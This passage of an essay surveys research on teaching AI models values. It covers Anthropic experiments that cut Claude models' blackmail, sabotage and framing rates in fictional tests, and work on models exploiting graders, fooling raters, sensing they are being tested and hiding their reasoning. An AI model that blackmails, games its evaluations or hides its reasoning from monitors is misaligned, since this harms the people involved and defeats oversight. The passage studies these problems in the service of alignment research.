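Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic did try to teach values, and had more success. They wanted to stop Claude models from resorting to blackmail, sabotaging research or framing people for crimes in fictional tests. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had pretrained both before it published the blackmail scenario, so neither model could have read about it.

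Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI system behaving well in similar scenarios reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the system also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehavior in a separate, broader set of automated tests.

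Training worked better with a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice. With 3 million tokens, it achieved the same reduction as 85 million tokens of the similar scenarios, and the resulting model did best on the broader tests. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude Sonnet 4 revised each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude. This step made a large difference, since the rate was 19 percent without it.

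Claude Sonnet 4 thus helped write the advice that corrected its own behavior. When given the constitution, it could explain why a person in a difficult situation shouldn't cheat, although it sometimes cheated in such situations itself. This fits Wentworth's hope better than anything else so far. A fairly small amount of data seems to have connected the model's behavior to something it already understood, and the effect extended to situations unlike the data. Training a base model on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AI systems, also reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. This improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

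One reader suggested a less favorable explanation, that the training might have made the model more likely to think it was in an alignment test rather than a ridiculous role-play. The models also had not fully taken on the character that the documents describe. They misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, and they gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked what "you" believe. Kutasov and colleagues do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its grader in training that rewards this, the problem Højmark and colleagues studied.

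Seven months later, Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, was more pessimistic about alignment training as a whole. He thinks it often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since most of Kutasov and colleagues' first attempts also had narrow effects. Their results show that some training generalizes, but Lindsey's experience suggests that developers can't yet rely on this.

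### Why learned values might be close to ours

Millidge is more hopeful than most about how learned values will generalize. He rejects the argument that an AI system is bound to go wrong because only a tiny fraction of possible reward functions are acceptable. By the same reasoning, nobody could learn anything from examples, since infinitely many rules fit any set of them. Learners succeed because they favor simple rules, and Millidge expects networks to favor rules about values that are close to ours. People love to discuss right and wrong, so there is an enormous amount of text to learn from. He also thinks people acquire their own values through a similar learning process, probably with similar inductive biases.

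Armstrong and Mindermann's objection to relying on simplicity is weaker here. They considered a learner given only behavior, while Millidge considers a reward model trained on situations people have already rated. The ratings show that some behavior is a mistake, which behavior alone can't show.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, provide some evidence for the part about inductive biases. They asked people and language models how similar various actions were to each other, and had people rate the actions for ethics, honesty, fairness and other values. A simple learning program then had to discover the ratings by trying out actions, using one model's similarity judgments to generalize. In the simplest case, it has feedback y₀ and y₁ on two actions and predicts the rating of a new one as

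ŷ = c · (y₀ + y₁) / (1 + d)

where c is the similarity of the new action to the other two and d is their similarity to each other. Suppose stealing candy and stealing a toy each earned a penalty of −1, and d is 0.5. A learner that considers stealing a book similar to both, with c = 0.6, expects a rating of −0.8. A learner that sees little resemblance, with c = 0.1, expects −0.13 and may well go ahead and steal the book. In the experiments, programs that used more human-like similarity judgments learned the ratings faster, chose fewer bad actions along the way and generalized better.

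Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations helpful but not sufficient. The ratings were also judgments of short descriptions, which models already handle well. Millidge's argument is most convincing for such judgments, because people write so many of them down. It is less convincing for considered values, about which there is less text and more disagreement. It is also uncertain how similar the two learning processes are, since people learn what matters to them partly from hunger, pain and each other's company, while a language model learns from descriptions of these. Millidge is unsure how large the differences will be, but thinks researchers can measure them in existing networks. He also thinks a reward model may still fail when a capable planner searches for its weak points.

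### What prediction doesn't supply

All of these methods need a view about which human responses are mistakes, and a model can't get that view from predicting people accurately. This view is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. If developers treat every rating as correct, they train the model to count answers that fooled the raters as good. They can do better by giving raters more time or having experts check a sample, but then they have decided that the slower or more expert judgment is correct.

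Developers also have to choose whose values to use. Barnett compared GPT-4 with an average person, but even if a model predicts the average answer to a moral question very accurately, that isn't a reason to act on the answer. Kutasov and colleagues used a constitution their own company had written. The pretrained model contributed a great deal to the result because it could work out what a general principle implies for a copyright dispute, but it could presumably have done the same with a different constitution. In the bar example, the owner, the man's doctor and his friends would each write different instructions for an assistant, and a good predictor could follow any of them.

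Finally, someone has to test the model in situations unlike its training. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. A good score on a test that resembles the model's training can therefore hide the problem the test was meant to find. Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but Lindsey reports that Anthropic's newest models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down. This is one reason his team now puts more effort into monitoring internal activity.

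The approach of Højmark and colleagues suggests another check. The bar owner could change what the assistant believes about how she rates its work, and see whether it still offers the man the soda. She could do this even though nobody can compare the assistant's choices with the man's considered values on an evening that hasn't happened yet.
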